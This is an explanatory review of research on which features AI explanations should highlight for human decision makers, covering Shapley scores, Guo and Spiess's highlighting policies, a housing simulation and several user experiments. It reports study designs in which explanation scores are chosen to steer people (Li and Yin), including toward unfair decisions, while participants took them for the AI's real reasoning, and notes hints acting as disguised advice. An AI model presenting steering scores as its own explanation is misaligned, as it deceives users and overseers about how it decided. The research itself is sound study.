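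In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But average trust on a five-point scale was 3.91 with plain explanations and 3.72 with cognitive forcing, a difference that was not statistically significant. A designer comparing these averages would not have suspected that people in the forcing group were more than three times as likely to answer correctly when the AI was wrong.

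Professional training doesn't remove the problem. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned doctors to diagnose a simulated case with or without an exercise meant to counter bias. The study did not involve AI. The doctors believed the exercise worked, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

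## Which features should be shown to someone who can read only a few?

A reader who sees only a few features has to guess the rest, so a good selection leaves as few harmful wrong guesses as possible. Ranking features by importance scores can waste space on facts the reader could have worked out. Selection rules that account for what the reader will infer beat fixed lists in theory and in simulation, though the best simulated results depend on software that already has the answer.

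### Why the highest scores can be the wrong choice

Suppose a model estimates house values from floor area, number of rooms and lot size, with weights of 2, 2 and 1.5. One house is a unit above average on all three, so its estimated value is 5.5 above average. Floor area and number of rooms always rise and fall together, lot size is unrelated to either, and the reader knows this. The screen can show only two features.

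For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, which gives scores of 2, 2 and 1.5. The variant of SHAP that accounts for correlations gives the same scores here, because it splits the credit for the matching pair equally. LIME would produce the same order if it recovered the model's weights.

| Features shown | What the reader assumes about the third | Reader's estimate | Error |
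|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, rooms (highest scores) | Lot size is average | 4 | 1.5 |
| Floor area, lot size | Rooms match floor area | 5.5 | 0 |

Choosing a pair of features by scoring each one separately is a mistake, even though the scores describe the model perfectly. A reader who already knows the floor area gains nothing from also seeing the number of rooms.

Statisticians have long known about this problem from choosing inputs for a model. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, warned that picking the most relevant variables usually gives a worse predictor than picking a useful set, particularly when some variables are redundant. They also showed that correlated features aren't always redundant. Two measurements of the same quantity with independent errors are correlated, but averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2. So it would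 also be a mistake never to show two correlated features.

A redundant feature can get a high Shapley value because the average includes orders in which its substitutes have not yet been added. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which the first feature determines the second, the second determines the third and the third determines the outcome, with some noise at each step. Once the third is known, the other two add nothing, yet the Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, respectively. A reader shown only the top two features would therefore see the third and the second, even though the second adds nothing. In a setting with two features, *WeightedSHAP* (2022) found that the more correlated they were, the more often the Shapley value failed to pick the more influential one.

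MinShap replaces the average with the smallest contribution a feature makes in any order. In the chain, this gives 0, 0 and 1, so only the third feature gets a positive score. But it would fail on the house, where floor area and number of rooms would both score zero because each adds nothing once the other is known. A designer who kept only features with positive scores would show lot size alone and leave the reader wrong by 4. Zheng and Raskutti assume that there is a unique smallest set of sufficient features, which rules out exact duplicates like these.

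### What the reader infers from a selection

Guo and Spiess start from the reader instead of the model. Their highlighting policy, σ, assigns each case *x* a set *I* of at most *k* features. The reader sees which features are in the set and their values, then makes a best guess about the rest. In the basic version, the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the reader's guesses and the true values, taken over all features. The designer and the reader both want this loss to be small, and the reader knows how the features are distributed and correlated.

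The two kinds of reader differ in what they learn from the selection:

- A naive reader uses P(X | X_I), the probabilities given the values shown.
- A sophisticated reader uses P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I), the probabilities given those values and the fact that the policy chose this set.

If a software-generated summary of a CV doesn't mention dismissals, a naive hiring manager assumes the usual chance that the candidate has been dismissed. A sophisticated manager who knows that the software always reports dismissals concludes that there were none.

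A simple example shows how much the policy and the reader each matter. Suppose a file contains 100 unrelated yes-or-no features, each with a 20% chance of being "yes", and the reader can see ten. A reader who knows only the 20% rate guesses 0.2 for each hidden feature. The squared error of that guess is 0.64 if the answer is "yes", 0.04 if it is "no", and 0.16 on average.

A fixed list shows the same ten features in every file. The other 90 features have an average error of 0.16, for a total of 14.4, or 0.144 per feature when averaged over all 100.

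A policy that chooses features case by case can instead show ten of the roughly 20 that are "yes", because a naive reader would get these most wrong. The reader still guesses 0.2 for every hidden feature. The squared error is then 0.64 for each of the roughly ten hidden "yes" features and 0.04 for each of the 80 "no" features, for a total of 9.6.

A sophisticated reader can do better if the software goes down the file in a fixed order and shows the first ten "yes" features it finds. It will usually have to check about 50. The reader can infer that the 40 it passed over are all "no", and is uncertain only about the last 50, each of which adds 0.16 to the loss.

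| Policy and reader | Loss per feature |
|---|---|
| Fixed list, either reader | 0.144 |
| Case-by-case choice, naive reader | 0.096 |
| Case-by-case choice, sophisticated reader | 0.080 |

These figures are exact only in the limit of very many features. Choosing features case by case cuts the naive reader's loss by a third, and a sophisticated reader's loss is a sixth lower still. With room for 20 features, the policy could show nearly every "yes". The naive reader's loss would then fall to 0.032, compared with 0.128 for a fixed list, and the sophisticated reader's loss would approach zero.

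A fixed list and case-by-case choice show very different features when some features are more common than others. The best fixed list contains the features whose values are hardest to guess, which are those with closest to a 50% chance of being present. A penicillin allergy that affects 2% of patients would never be on that list, because guessing "no" is nearly always right. Case-by-case choice would leave the allergy out for most patients but put it first for those who have it, because guessing "no" for them would be badly wrong.

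### Why designing for sophisticated readers is risky

A sophisticated reader learns from which features are shown, so a designer can use that choice as a code. Guo and Spiess give an example with two features, only one of which can be shown. The first feature is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or a large odd number (9 in the table below), and all four combinations are equally likely. The policy shows the first feature if the sum of the two is odd and the second if it is even.

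| True values | Sum | Shown | Naive guess for the hidden feature | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Even | Second is 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 9 | Even | Second is 9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 9 | Odd | First is 0 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 1 and 0 | Odd | First is 1 | 4.5 | 20.25 |

A reader who knows the code can always work out both values. For example, when shown "first is 0", this reader knows that the sum is odd, so the second must be 9. A naive reader has an average loss of 10.25, but would have a loss of only 0.25 if always shown the second feature. Replacing 9 with a large enough number can make this gap as large as one likes.

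Designing for naive readers can also leave sophisticated readers with a higher loss than necessary. If both features can be 0 or 9, no policy is better for a naive reader than always showing the first, which leaves a loss of 20.25. A sophisticated reader would have the same loss under that policy, but a code could have reduced it to zero. Still, a sophisticated reader never does worse than a naive one under the same policy, provided that both have the right probabilities. A designer who doesn't know which kind of reader will use the software can therefore limit the loss by designing for the naive one.

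Training can produce such codes unintentionally. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) studies explanation methods that train one model to select features and another to predict the answer from the selection. It proves that if the features fully determine the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best-scoring selector never needs to pick more than one feature per case. Which feature it picks can represent the answer, whatever that feature's value. The designer would see excellent accuracy, but the explanation would be useless to a person who doesn't know the code.

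The best policy for sophisticated readers is also hard to compute. With *d* yes-or-no features and room for one, the reader can receive only 2*d* + 1 different messages, because the software can show one feature with either of its two values or show nothing. The reader can't distinguish between cases that produce the same message, so they must make a single best guess for the whole group. Moving one case into a different group changes the best guess for every other case in both groups, so the software can't solve the cases one at a time. Guo and Spiess proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every version of it in a reasonable time as the number of cases and features grows. They showed that solving it would also solve the known NP-hard problem of dividing points into two clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster.

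A naive reader's response depends only on the values shown, not on which features the policy would show in other cases. The software can therefore choose features for each case separately, which makes the best policy practical to compute when *k* is small.

Complex policies don't always do much better than simple ones. Guo and Spiess also consider two unrelated, normally distributed features, again with room to show only one. Showing whichever is further from its average leaves a loss of about 0.36. The best complex policy they could find by computer reduces a sophisticated reader's loss to about 0.28, but it divides the possible cases into irregular regions that nobody could be expected to remember.

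### Are real readers naive or sophisticated?

Experiments suggest people fall somewhere in between. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) paired senders with receivers. The sender saw a set of grades from A to D, which were noisy evidence about whether a hidden state was high or low, and could show the receiver one or three of them. The receiver then estimated the chance that the state was high. Senders wanted this estimate as high as possible, and receivers knew how many grades the sender had to choose from.

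Receivers put the chance at 82% on average when the sender had only one grade and it was an A, and at 64% when the sender had picked the A from 50 grades. They understood that an A picked from 50 grades was weaker evidence, but they didn't discount it enough. Across versions of the experiment, they made between 64% and 80% of the adjustment that would have been best given how senders behaved. Farina and colleagues found that a mixture of naive and sophisticated receivers could explain the pattern.

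People reading highlights are probably more naive than these receivers, who knew how much evidence was available and that the sender wanted to influence them. A doctor using a hospital's software has less reason to wonder why it shows one fact and not another, and usually doesn't know the selection rule. Designing for naive readers, as Guo and Spiess recommend, therefore seems sensible.

### Four rules for choosing features

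Guo and Spiess describe four ways to choose features for a naive reader.

| Rule | How it chooses | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Tries every set of up to *k* features and keeps the one with the lowest loss | Only what a sophisticated reader would infer, but it is often too slow |
| Deviation | Shows the *k* features furthest from their averages | Correlations, and how much each feature matters to the decision |
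| Marginal | Scores each feature by how much it would reduce the loss if shown alone, then shows the top *k* | Overlap between the chosen features |
| Greedy | Adds the feature that most reduces the remaining loss, rescores the others and repeats, stopping early if nothing helps | Features that help only in combination |

Enumeration is the only one of the four that always finds the best set. With 43 features, it has to test 13,288 sets per case to choose up to three, which is easy for a computer. Choosing ten would mean testing about 1.9 billion sets per case.

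In the house example, if the loss is the squared error in the reader's estimate, the marginal rule makes the same mistake as the importance scores. Showing only floor area or only the number of rooms would reduce the loss from 30.25 to 2.25, while showing only lot size would reduce it to 16, so the rule picks the matching pair, floor area and number of rooms. The deviation rule can't distinguish the three features, because each is one unit above average. The greedy rule picks floor area first and then lot size, because the number of rooms would add nothing once floor area is shown.

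When features are independent yes-or-no facts and the loss counts errors on all of them, the deviation, marginal and greedy rules choose the same features as enumeration. Guo and Spiess also proved that the deviation rule stays close to the best policy when correlations are weak, but this guarantee can be loose. With 100 yes-or-no features and ten shown, suppose seeing the ten never changes the expected value of another feature by more than 0.01. Under the guarantee, the total loss could still be 3.6 above the best possible, which is large compared with the 9.6 in the earlier example.

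### When a true fact makes the reader's guess worse

When features are correlated, showing a naive reader one more fact can increase the loss. Suppose an engineer knows that a pump is equally likely to have only fault A, only fault B or no fault. The pump actually has no fault. If the screen shows nothing, the engineer gives each fault a one-in-three chance, for a squared error of 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If the screen shows that fault A is absent, the engineer gives fault B a one-in-two chance, and the error rises to 0.25. The error rises even though the fact is true and the engineer reasons correctly, because ruling out fault A makes fault B look more likely.

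When only one feature can be shown, the best policy is therefore to show the fault if there is one and nothing otherwise. The greedy rule does this and has an average loss of 0.074 over the three possibilities. The deviation and marginal rules always show a feature, and their average loss is 0.083. A sophisticated engineer would do better still under the greedy rule, because they could infer from a blank screen that the pump is sound.

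With room for two features, the greedy rule becomes the worst of the three. The deviation and marginal rules show that both faults are absent, which brings their loss to zero. The greedy rule evaluates the two facts one at a time. Either fact alone would make the engineer's guess worse, so the rule shows nothing and its loss remains 0.074.

Removing the early stop would fix this case but not every case. Guo and Spiess give another example, in which only two of three features can be shown. The greedy rule starts with the feature that helps most by itself, so it misses the best pair, which the simple deviation rule finds. A designer can't assume that a more elaborate rule will always choose better, although the greedy rule usually does well when the features resemble those of real houses.

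### Readers who misjudge a feature

These results assume that the reader knows what each feature implies. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, consider readers who don't. In their example, a doctor estimates a patient's risk from up to three independent tests, each scaled to an average of zero and a variance of one.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
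|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weight the doctor gives it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Added error if the doctor sees it | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Added error if the doctor doesn't | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Leaving a test out adds the square of its true weight to the average squared error, and showing it adds the square of the doctor's mistake about that weight. Showing all three tests gives an error of 0.2525, worse than the 0.14 from showing none. Showing only tests 2 and 3 gives the lowest error, 0.0925. Test 1 is the most informative and would come first in any ranking by importance, but the doctor overreacts to it so much that showing it increases the error.

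The answer changes if the doctor can learn. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight by using it once. Showing all three tests gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Showing only tests 2 and 3 gives an error of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after that, because the doctor never learns to use test 1. Over three patients, the total error is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.2725 with only two. Noti and colleagues proved that the best set becomes more informative as the designer gives more weight to future decisions and as people learn faster.

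This approach requires the designer to know how each reader misjudges each feature, which importance scores don't measure. Noti and colleagues acknowledge that it also raises an ethical problem. Withholding a confusing test may be reasonable when little is at stake, but it is harder to defend steering a doctor towards costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives.

### The housing simulation

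Guo and Spiess tried their rules on data about 1,521 owner-occupied homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, from the 2021 and 2023 American Housing Survey. The data covered 44 features of each home, including size, heating system, ratings of the neighbourhood and the owner's estimate of its market value. The software could show any feature except that estimate.

The study simulated the reader with a formula instead of testing people. The formula used the average of every feature and all the correlations between them to replace each hidden value with its expected value. Half of the loss came from the error in the estimated price (on a logarithmic scale), and half from errors about the other features, with more weight on those that help to predict the price. The researchers scaled the loss so that showing no features gives a loss of 1.

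| Policy | 1 feature | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same features for every home** | | | |
| Largest importance weights | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Most useful when shown alone | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Stepwise, allowing for overlap | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| **Features chosen for each home** | | | |
| Deviation | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Marginal | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Greedy | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
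| Enumeration | 0.39 | 0.23 | – |
| *All 43 features* | | | *0.24* |

With ten features, the greedy rule's loss was 58% lower than that of the best fixed list. The rule also came fairly close to the best possible choice in cases where the researchers could check it by enumerating the options.

Overlap between features mattered a good deal. Ranking features by how useful each was alone produced a fixed list of floor area, bathrooms, total rooms, bedrooms and number of floors, which give much the same information about a house. The stepwise list instead began with floor area, type of building and whether the owner also owns the lot. Among the policies that chose features for each home, the marginal rule matched the greedy rule on the first feature but improved little after that, probably because it kept adding facts that the reader could already infer.

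Choosing features case by case was not enough by itself. The deviation rule did worse than all three fixed lists when ten features were shown, and showing only a home's most unusual fact was barely better than showing nothing.

The researchers also simulated sophisticated readers, showing them up to three features. On artificial homes drawn from the distribution that the reader's formula assumed, sophistication reduced the loss with three greedily chosen features from 0.27 to 0.23. On the real homes, it increased the loss from 0.25 to 0.26. Guo and Spiess think this is because real homes don't follow the assumed distribution. To infer something from a missing feature, a reader must know precisely when the software would leave it out, so a reader with a slightly wrong picture of the housing market may do better to use only the features shown.

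### How ten features beat 43

Showing the ten features chosen by the greedy rule left a loss of 0.16, compared with 0.24 for showing all 43. When the researchers set no limit on the number of features, the rule selected a median of 25 and the loss fell to 0.13. Guo and Spiess explain that features with little connection to the price can add noise to the reader's estimate, as the fact about fault A did for the engineer.

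The software had an advantage because it used each home's actual value, which the reader couldn't see, to decide which features to show. The greedy rule chose them by calculating the reader's loss for that home, and half of that loss was the gap between the reader's estimate and the actual value.

Suppose that all 43 features together suggest a price of $320,000, but the owner values the home at $400,000. The software can move the reader's guess closer to $400,000 by showing the large floor area and second bathroom and leaving out the ageing furnace. If the owner had valued the same home at $250,000, the software would have shown the furnace. The facts shown are true in both cases, but the software chooses them to fit the owner's valuation.

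*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that a selection of features can predict the right answer better, on average, than the full set does, but only if the features were selected with knowledge of that answer. The proof assumes ideal predictions and a different measure of error, so it doesn't apply exactly to the simulation, where the reader's formula is only an approximation. Still, knowing the value seems to have made a large difference in the simulation. With all 43 features visible, the entire loss of 0.24 comes from the price. Even if the reader could work out all the other features perfectly from the ten chosen ones, the price error would still have to be about a third smaller than it is with all 43 visible.

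This limits what we can conclude from the simulation about real decisions. If software had a home's value, it could simply display it, and when a loan officer is deciding, nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay. The software could instead choose features that bring the reader's estimate close to the model's prediction, which is how Guo and Spiess define the loss in the theoretical part of their paper. By that measure, a reader who saw all 43 features would make no error, so showing ten could come close but never do better. Nobody has reported how much of the greedy rule's 58% advantage would remain. The deviation rule was the only case-by-case policy that didn't use the value, and it did badly, but it also ignores correlations, so it isn't a fair test of choosing features case by case without the value.

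The theoretical argument for choosing features case by case doesn't have this weakness. In the example with 100 yes-or-no features, the reader is trying to learn facts already in the file, and the software can pick out the surprising ones without knowing the future.

### What follows for LIME

Guo and Spiess did not test LIME or SHAP, so we can only reason about how either would have ranked in their simulation. Both choose features for each case, which is an advantage over a fixed list. For a linear model, SHAP's score is the deviation rule's score multiplied by the feature's weight, so it would at least give low scores to unusual facts that hardly affect the price. But neither method rescores the remaining features after choosing the first or accounts for what the reader can already infer. On the housing data, both would probably choose several measures of a home's size.

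LIME and SHAP score features for or against one particular answer, so showing only the features that most support the predicted answer leaves out the evidence against it. This can also exaggerate the case for the prediction. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". Without the word "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of being readmitted might appear to have an 80% chance. Ranking words by the size of their scores and ignoring the sign, as Lai and Tan did with hotel reviews, would keep the strongest opposing words but not the weaker ones.

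To avoid this, Jethani and colleagues propose choosing features that give each possible answer about the same probability as the whole file does. If a patient's full record implies a 55% chance of readmission, the selected parts should imply about 55% too. They built a version of SHAP, SHAP-KL, that scores features this way.

A designer could use the same target with the greedy rule, which would also deal with overlap. The software would then need to predict what a person will conclude from each possible selection. That was easy in the housing simulation, because the reader was a formula. We have no such formula for a hotel guest or a loan officer, and in the experiments with real highlights, people often responded in ways that no formula of this kind would have predicted, such as following a model more readily because some random words were highlighted in blue.

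## Does choosing explanations by their effect on people beat LIME?

Researchers can approximate the missing formula by training a model on recorded human decisions. In a direct comparison, importance scores chosen with such a model made people more accurate than LIME's or SHAP's scores did on three of four tasks. But those scores no longer described the AI they appeared to explain, and participants didn't notice. Methods that keep the real scores and change only which ones stand out have also helped in some tests.

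### Learning how people respond to scores

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to make four kinds of decision: whether someone in census records earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a short text was biased, and whether a short text was toxic. An AI recommended an answer in every case.

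The researchers first recorded how people react to explanations. They showed participants the AI's recommendation with scores from LIME, from SHAP, or from an altered version in which they had randomly hidden some scores and enlarged others. The altered version let them record reactions to displays that neither method would have produced. Each participant judged 15 cases.

They used these records to train a *human response model*, which predicts what a person will decide after seeing a given explanation. It is a small neural network with four inputs: the features of the case, the AI's recommendation, the scores, and each feature multiplied by its score. The last input is included because a high score may draw attention to a feature and so give its value more weight in the person's decision.

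| Task | AI's accuracy | People recorded | Decisions recorded | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 78 | 1,170 | 74% |
| Reoffending | 62% | 80 | 1,200 | 79% |
| Bias | 79% | 72 | 1,080 | 65% |
| Toxicity | 86% | 42 | 630 | 76% |

The last column gives the response model's accuracy on decisions not used to train it. Li and Yin consider these results reasonable, but the simple rule "people follow the AI" would also predict many decisions correctly, so the percentages don't show how much the response model learned about the effect of the scores themselves.

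### Choosing scores that lead to a better decision

The software also needs a decision to steer a person towards. Nobody knows the right answer when the decision is due, so Li and Yin used an existing statistical method to combine the AI's recommendation with a decision that a person had made without the AI. They made this combined answer the *target decision* because it was generally more accurate than either the AI or people alone.

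The software then looks for the scores that are most likely to produce this decision, according to the response model. In symbols, *x* is the case, *y* is the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1), *H* is the response model and *e′* is the new list of scores. The software minimises

loss( H(x, y, e′), target decision ), subject to sign( Σ e′ ) = sign( y )

The loss is large when the response model gives the target decision a low probability. The condition on the right requires the scores to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it.

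In this invented example, the AI predicts that a person earns more than $50,000, but the target decision is that they earn less.

| Feature | LIME's scores | Chosen scores |
|---|---|---|
| Has a degree | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| Works in sales | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Is 24 years old | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Works 25 hours a week | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **+0.40** | **+0.02** |

Both totals are positive, so both explanations support the AI's recommendation. But the chosen scores make that support look weak, and a person who sees them is more likely to reject the recommendation. When the target decision agrees with the AI, the software searches for scores that make the recommendation convincing.

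The search starts from random numbers between −1 and 1, not from LIME's or SHAP's scores, although Li and Yin describe it as manipulating the AI's explanations. It changes the numbers in up to 100 small steps. The software repeats this five times and averages the results. It uses the AI's recommendation but has no access to the AI. Only the sign of their total connects the final scores to the way the AI reached its answer.

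### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

For each task, Li and Yin compared 46 to 84 new participants who saw the chosen scores with 59 to 85 people who saw LIME's scores and 60 to 89 who saw SHAP's. The chosen scores led to significantly higher accuracy on the income, reoffending and bias tasks. They made no significant difference on toxicity, where people who saw LIME or SHAP were already right more than 80% of the time.

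Participants who saw the chosen scores rated them about as transparent, useful and easy to understand as other participants rated LIME's and SHAP's, and trusted the AI about as much. So people thought the chosen scores revealed the AI's reasoning as well as real explanations did, even though those scores had almost no connection to the AI.

When Li and Yin used the same method to push people toward unfair decisions, participants' decisions became significantly less fair to particular groups on three of the four tasks, and again most people noticed nothing wrong. Because the method needs only records of people's responses and the AI's recommendations, Li and Yin argue that companies should protect such records from misuse.

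The experiment's design makes the gain in accuracy harder to interpret. Li and Yin used a separate round of recruitment for the people who saw the beneficial scores, rather than randomly assigning participants to those scores, LIME or SHAP. They adjusted for age, education, knowledge of AI and other differences, but this is less reliable than random assignment. Every participant also saw some kind of score, so the experiment can't show whether the beneficial scores were better than advice with no explanation.

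Another problem is that the software already had a better answer than the AI's and could have shown this target decision openly. For example, it could have told the participant that the AI predicts a high income but a more accurate combined estimate predicts a low one. The chosen scores only hinted at the disagreement. Proposition 1, which says that explanations add nothing for an ideal reader, doesn't apply to these scores because they depend on another person's independent judgement, which the reader can't work out from the features and the recommendation. Some or all of the benefit may have come from this extra information. If so, showing it openly might have helped more.

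### Greying out words that people consider irrelevant

A less drastic method keeps LIME's scores but plays down those that mean little to people. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included Lai and Tan from the hotel-review experiment, tested this on film reviews. Participants decided whether each review was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 85.2% of the time. The researchers had trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. LIME supplied ten words per review, which appeared in blue if they suggested a positive review and red if they suggested a negative one.

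The researchers used SP-LIME to pick ten sample reviews, then asked participants which words were relevant. Some participants wrote down the words they would rely on in each review. Others saw LIME's ten words and said whether they agreed that each was important. About 100 of these judgements were enough to train a simple model to predict whether a person would find any other word relevant. On new reviews, the software greyed out the highlighted words that this model classed as irrelevant.

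In the first experiment, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Some people saw LIME's original highlights, while the others saw highlights filtered by a model trained on their own judgements. The filtering had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09) or overreliance (p = 0.06). People who had written their own lists of words did worst. They supplied only 11 different words on average, mostly positive ones such as "masterpiece" and "amazing", whereas those who assessed LIME's words supplied 52. The filters built from the written lists often greyed out "best" and "like", which are useful for judging a review.

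The second experiment had 161 participants and used one filter for everyone. The filter was trained on the majority opinion of the earlier participants who had assessed LIME's words. For two of the four groups, the software drew reviews at random for each person, and the AI was again wrong about half of them.

| Randomly drawn reviews | LIME | Filtered LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
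| Agreement with the AI | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Overreliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Underreliance | 6.4% | 4.9% |

The first three differences were statistically significant. The underreliance figures can be calculated from the other rows, because the AI was right about exactly half of the reviews. Accuracy rose by 7.2 points while agreement with the AI fell, so persuading people to agree with the AI more often can't explain the gain. About nine-tenths of the gain came from people rejecting more of the AI's mistakes.

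A change in the highlighted words may explain this result. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of LIME's highlighted words supported the right answer, and filtering raised that share to 43.5%. When the AI was right, the share rose only from 77.7% to 79.2%. Words that mislead an AI, such as "this" or "to", often mean nothing to a person, so greying them out removes some of the apparent support for the AI's mistakes.

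In ordinary use, the AI would be wrong about only 15% of reviews. If people followed its right and wrong predictions as often as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. This gain would still be useful, but it is less than half the gain measured in the experiment.

The other two groups judged the same 20 reviews as in the first experiment, and filtering again did not improve accuracy. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the choice of reviews, because two of the 20 accounted for a large share of people's mistakes. Results from randomly drawn reviews are more likely to apply to other reviews. But each group had only about 40 people, and one success and two failures are not strong evidence that filtering improves accuracy. People shown filtered highlights felt they understood the AI better even on the original 20 reviews, where they were no more accurate.

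This method depends on people knowing which words matter. Readers of hotel reviews would probably grey out "Chicago", even though the word helps to identify fakes. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may disappear if the people whose opinions train the filter know little about the task, and suggest asking experts instead. They also point out that relevance isn't always the right aim. Someone debugging a model may want to see the features that look strange, and a refused loan applicant may want to see the ones they can change.

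### Highlighting what people have missed

Filtering by relevance favours words that people already recognise, but a designer could instead emphasise information that people tend to overlook. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues suggest first recording people's decisions without explanations, then selecting explanations that supply the information those decisions lack. They interpret the failure of the experiment on beer and book reviews in the same way, since the highlights there contained very little information that people's decisions didn't already reflect.

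The house-price experiment used ILIV-SHAP, a variant of SHAP. It applies SHAP's averaging to how much each feature improves the decision of an ideal reader who already knows a person's own guess.

Guo and colleagues preregistered their test, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They recruited 421 people, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses before and after seeing a model's prediction. One model used all six features of each house, while the other left out the two the researchers had disguised. The two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first could improve people's guesses more.

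People saw the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP's scores, or the prediction and SHAP's scores with certain features highlighted. The software highlighted a feature if its ILIV-SHAP score was above a set threshold. These are the results for the first model:

| What people saw | Reduction in error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
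| Prediction and SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| Prediction, SHAP and ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

SHAP's scores added nothing beyond the prediction itself, and the highlights added about one point. The effect is small, but the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the chosen scores or the filtered highlights, because the experiment included an advice-only baseline and assigned people at random.

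The highlights did not help with the second model. People who saw them reduced their error by 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 for everyone who used that model. If the three groups were similar in size, the other two averaged about 6.3. Highlighting particular features may therefore distract people when the model adds little to what they already know.

Guo and colleagues report how far people's prices were from the true ones, but not how closely people followed the model. The highlights could have reduced error by persuading people to move closer to the prediction in every case, or by helping them see when they should. The results for the second model suggest that the highlights did more than persuade. If they only made people follow the prediction more closely, they should have helped with both models, since the two were about equally accurate.

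The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because they created the gap in people's knowledge themselves, by disguising two features. A hospital would have to find out what its doctors overlook from records of their past decisions and the outcomes. Doctors also differ, so a highlight that helps one may give another no new information.

### Training a language model to write useful hints

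Importance scores can highlight a word but can't show what a reader should notice about it. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a method they call HD-RL to train a language model to write short hints instead. They chose the training reward to match what they wanted people to achieve.

Their participants judged whether Reddit posts were written by a person or an AI. The researchers collected 2,260 posts written before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 write a new version of each from a summary. Below each post, participants saw a list of hints, such as to look for em dashes or run-on sentences, but not the answer.

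The training had three steps.

1. Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers made 21,263 decisions with hints written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. They were right 51.3% of the time, little better than a coin toss.
2. The researchers used these decisions to train a human response model. When two sets of hints for the same post led to different accuracy, or tied, the response model scored 64.1% at ranking them, with half a point for each tie. On pairs that differed by at least 25 percentage points, it scored 72.4%.
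3. Qwen 3.6, an openly available language model, wrote eight sets of hints for each of a new group of posts. The response model estimated the probability, *q*, that a person reading each set would decide correctly. The reward was log *q*, minus small penalties for length and for departing too far from the original model's writing.

Because of the logarithm, the same drop in *q* lowers the reward more when *q* is already low. A fall from 90% to 80% lowers the reward by 0.12, but a fall from 30% to 20% lowers it by 0.41. The training therefore most strongly discourages hints that mislead nearly everyone.

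Shu and colleagues then tested several kinds of hints on 1,277 new participants, who made 14,789 decisions about 678 posts. The table gives rounded percentages of correct decisions.

| Source of the hints | All posts | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Language model trained on people's preferences | 54 | 63 | 45 |
| Language model trained to classify posts correctly | 55 | 61 | 48 |
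| Language model trained on simulated people | 55 | 62 | 48 |
| Language model trained on real decisions (HD-RL) | 64 | 67 | 61 |

People were right 63.8% of the time with HD-RL (95% interval 62.2 to 65.3), compared with 55.2% (53.5 to 56.8) with the best alternative, training on simulated people. HD-RL's advantage came mainly from posts written by AI, where none of the other hints raised accuracy above 50%.

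The researchers simulated people by asking a language model to make the same number of decisions as the volunteers. With the original hints, the model was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for real people. Shu and colleagues suspect that it could already recognise AI writing. A hint that is enough for a reader with that skill can be useless to others, so designers can't expect a language model to give the same results as real participants.

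Training on preferences failed for a different reason. People had no way of knowing which hints were good, so their choices gave the language model little information about how to help them. The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of hints. When a post was written by AI, and one set of hints suggested AI while the other suggested a human writer, people chose the correct set only 50.8% of the time. They still preferred the preference-trained hints to the original ones 62.2% of the time.

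### Do the hints explain anything?

HD-RL's hints seem to work partly as disguised advice. One AI-written post described someone as "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint can accurately describe that phrase either as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI writer, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. A language model classified 81.4% of HD-RL's hints on AI-written posts as suggesting an AI writer, compared with less than 40% for every other kind of hint.

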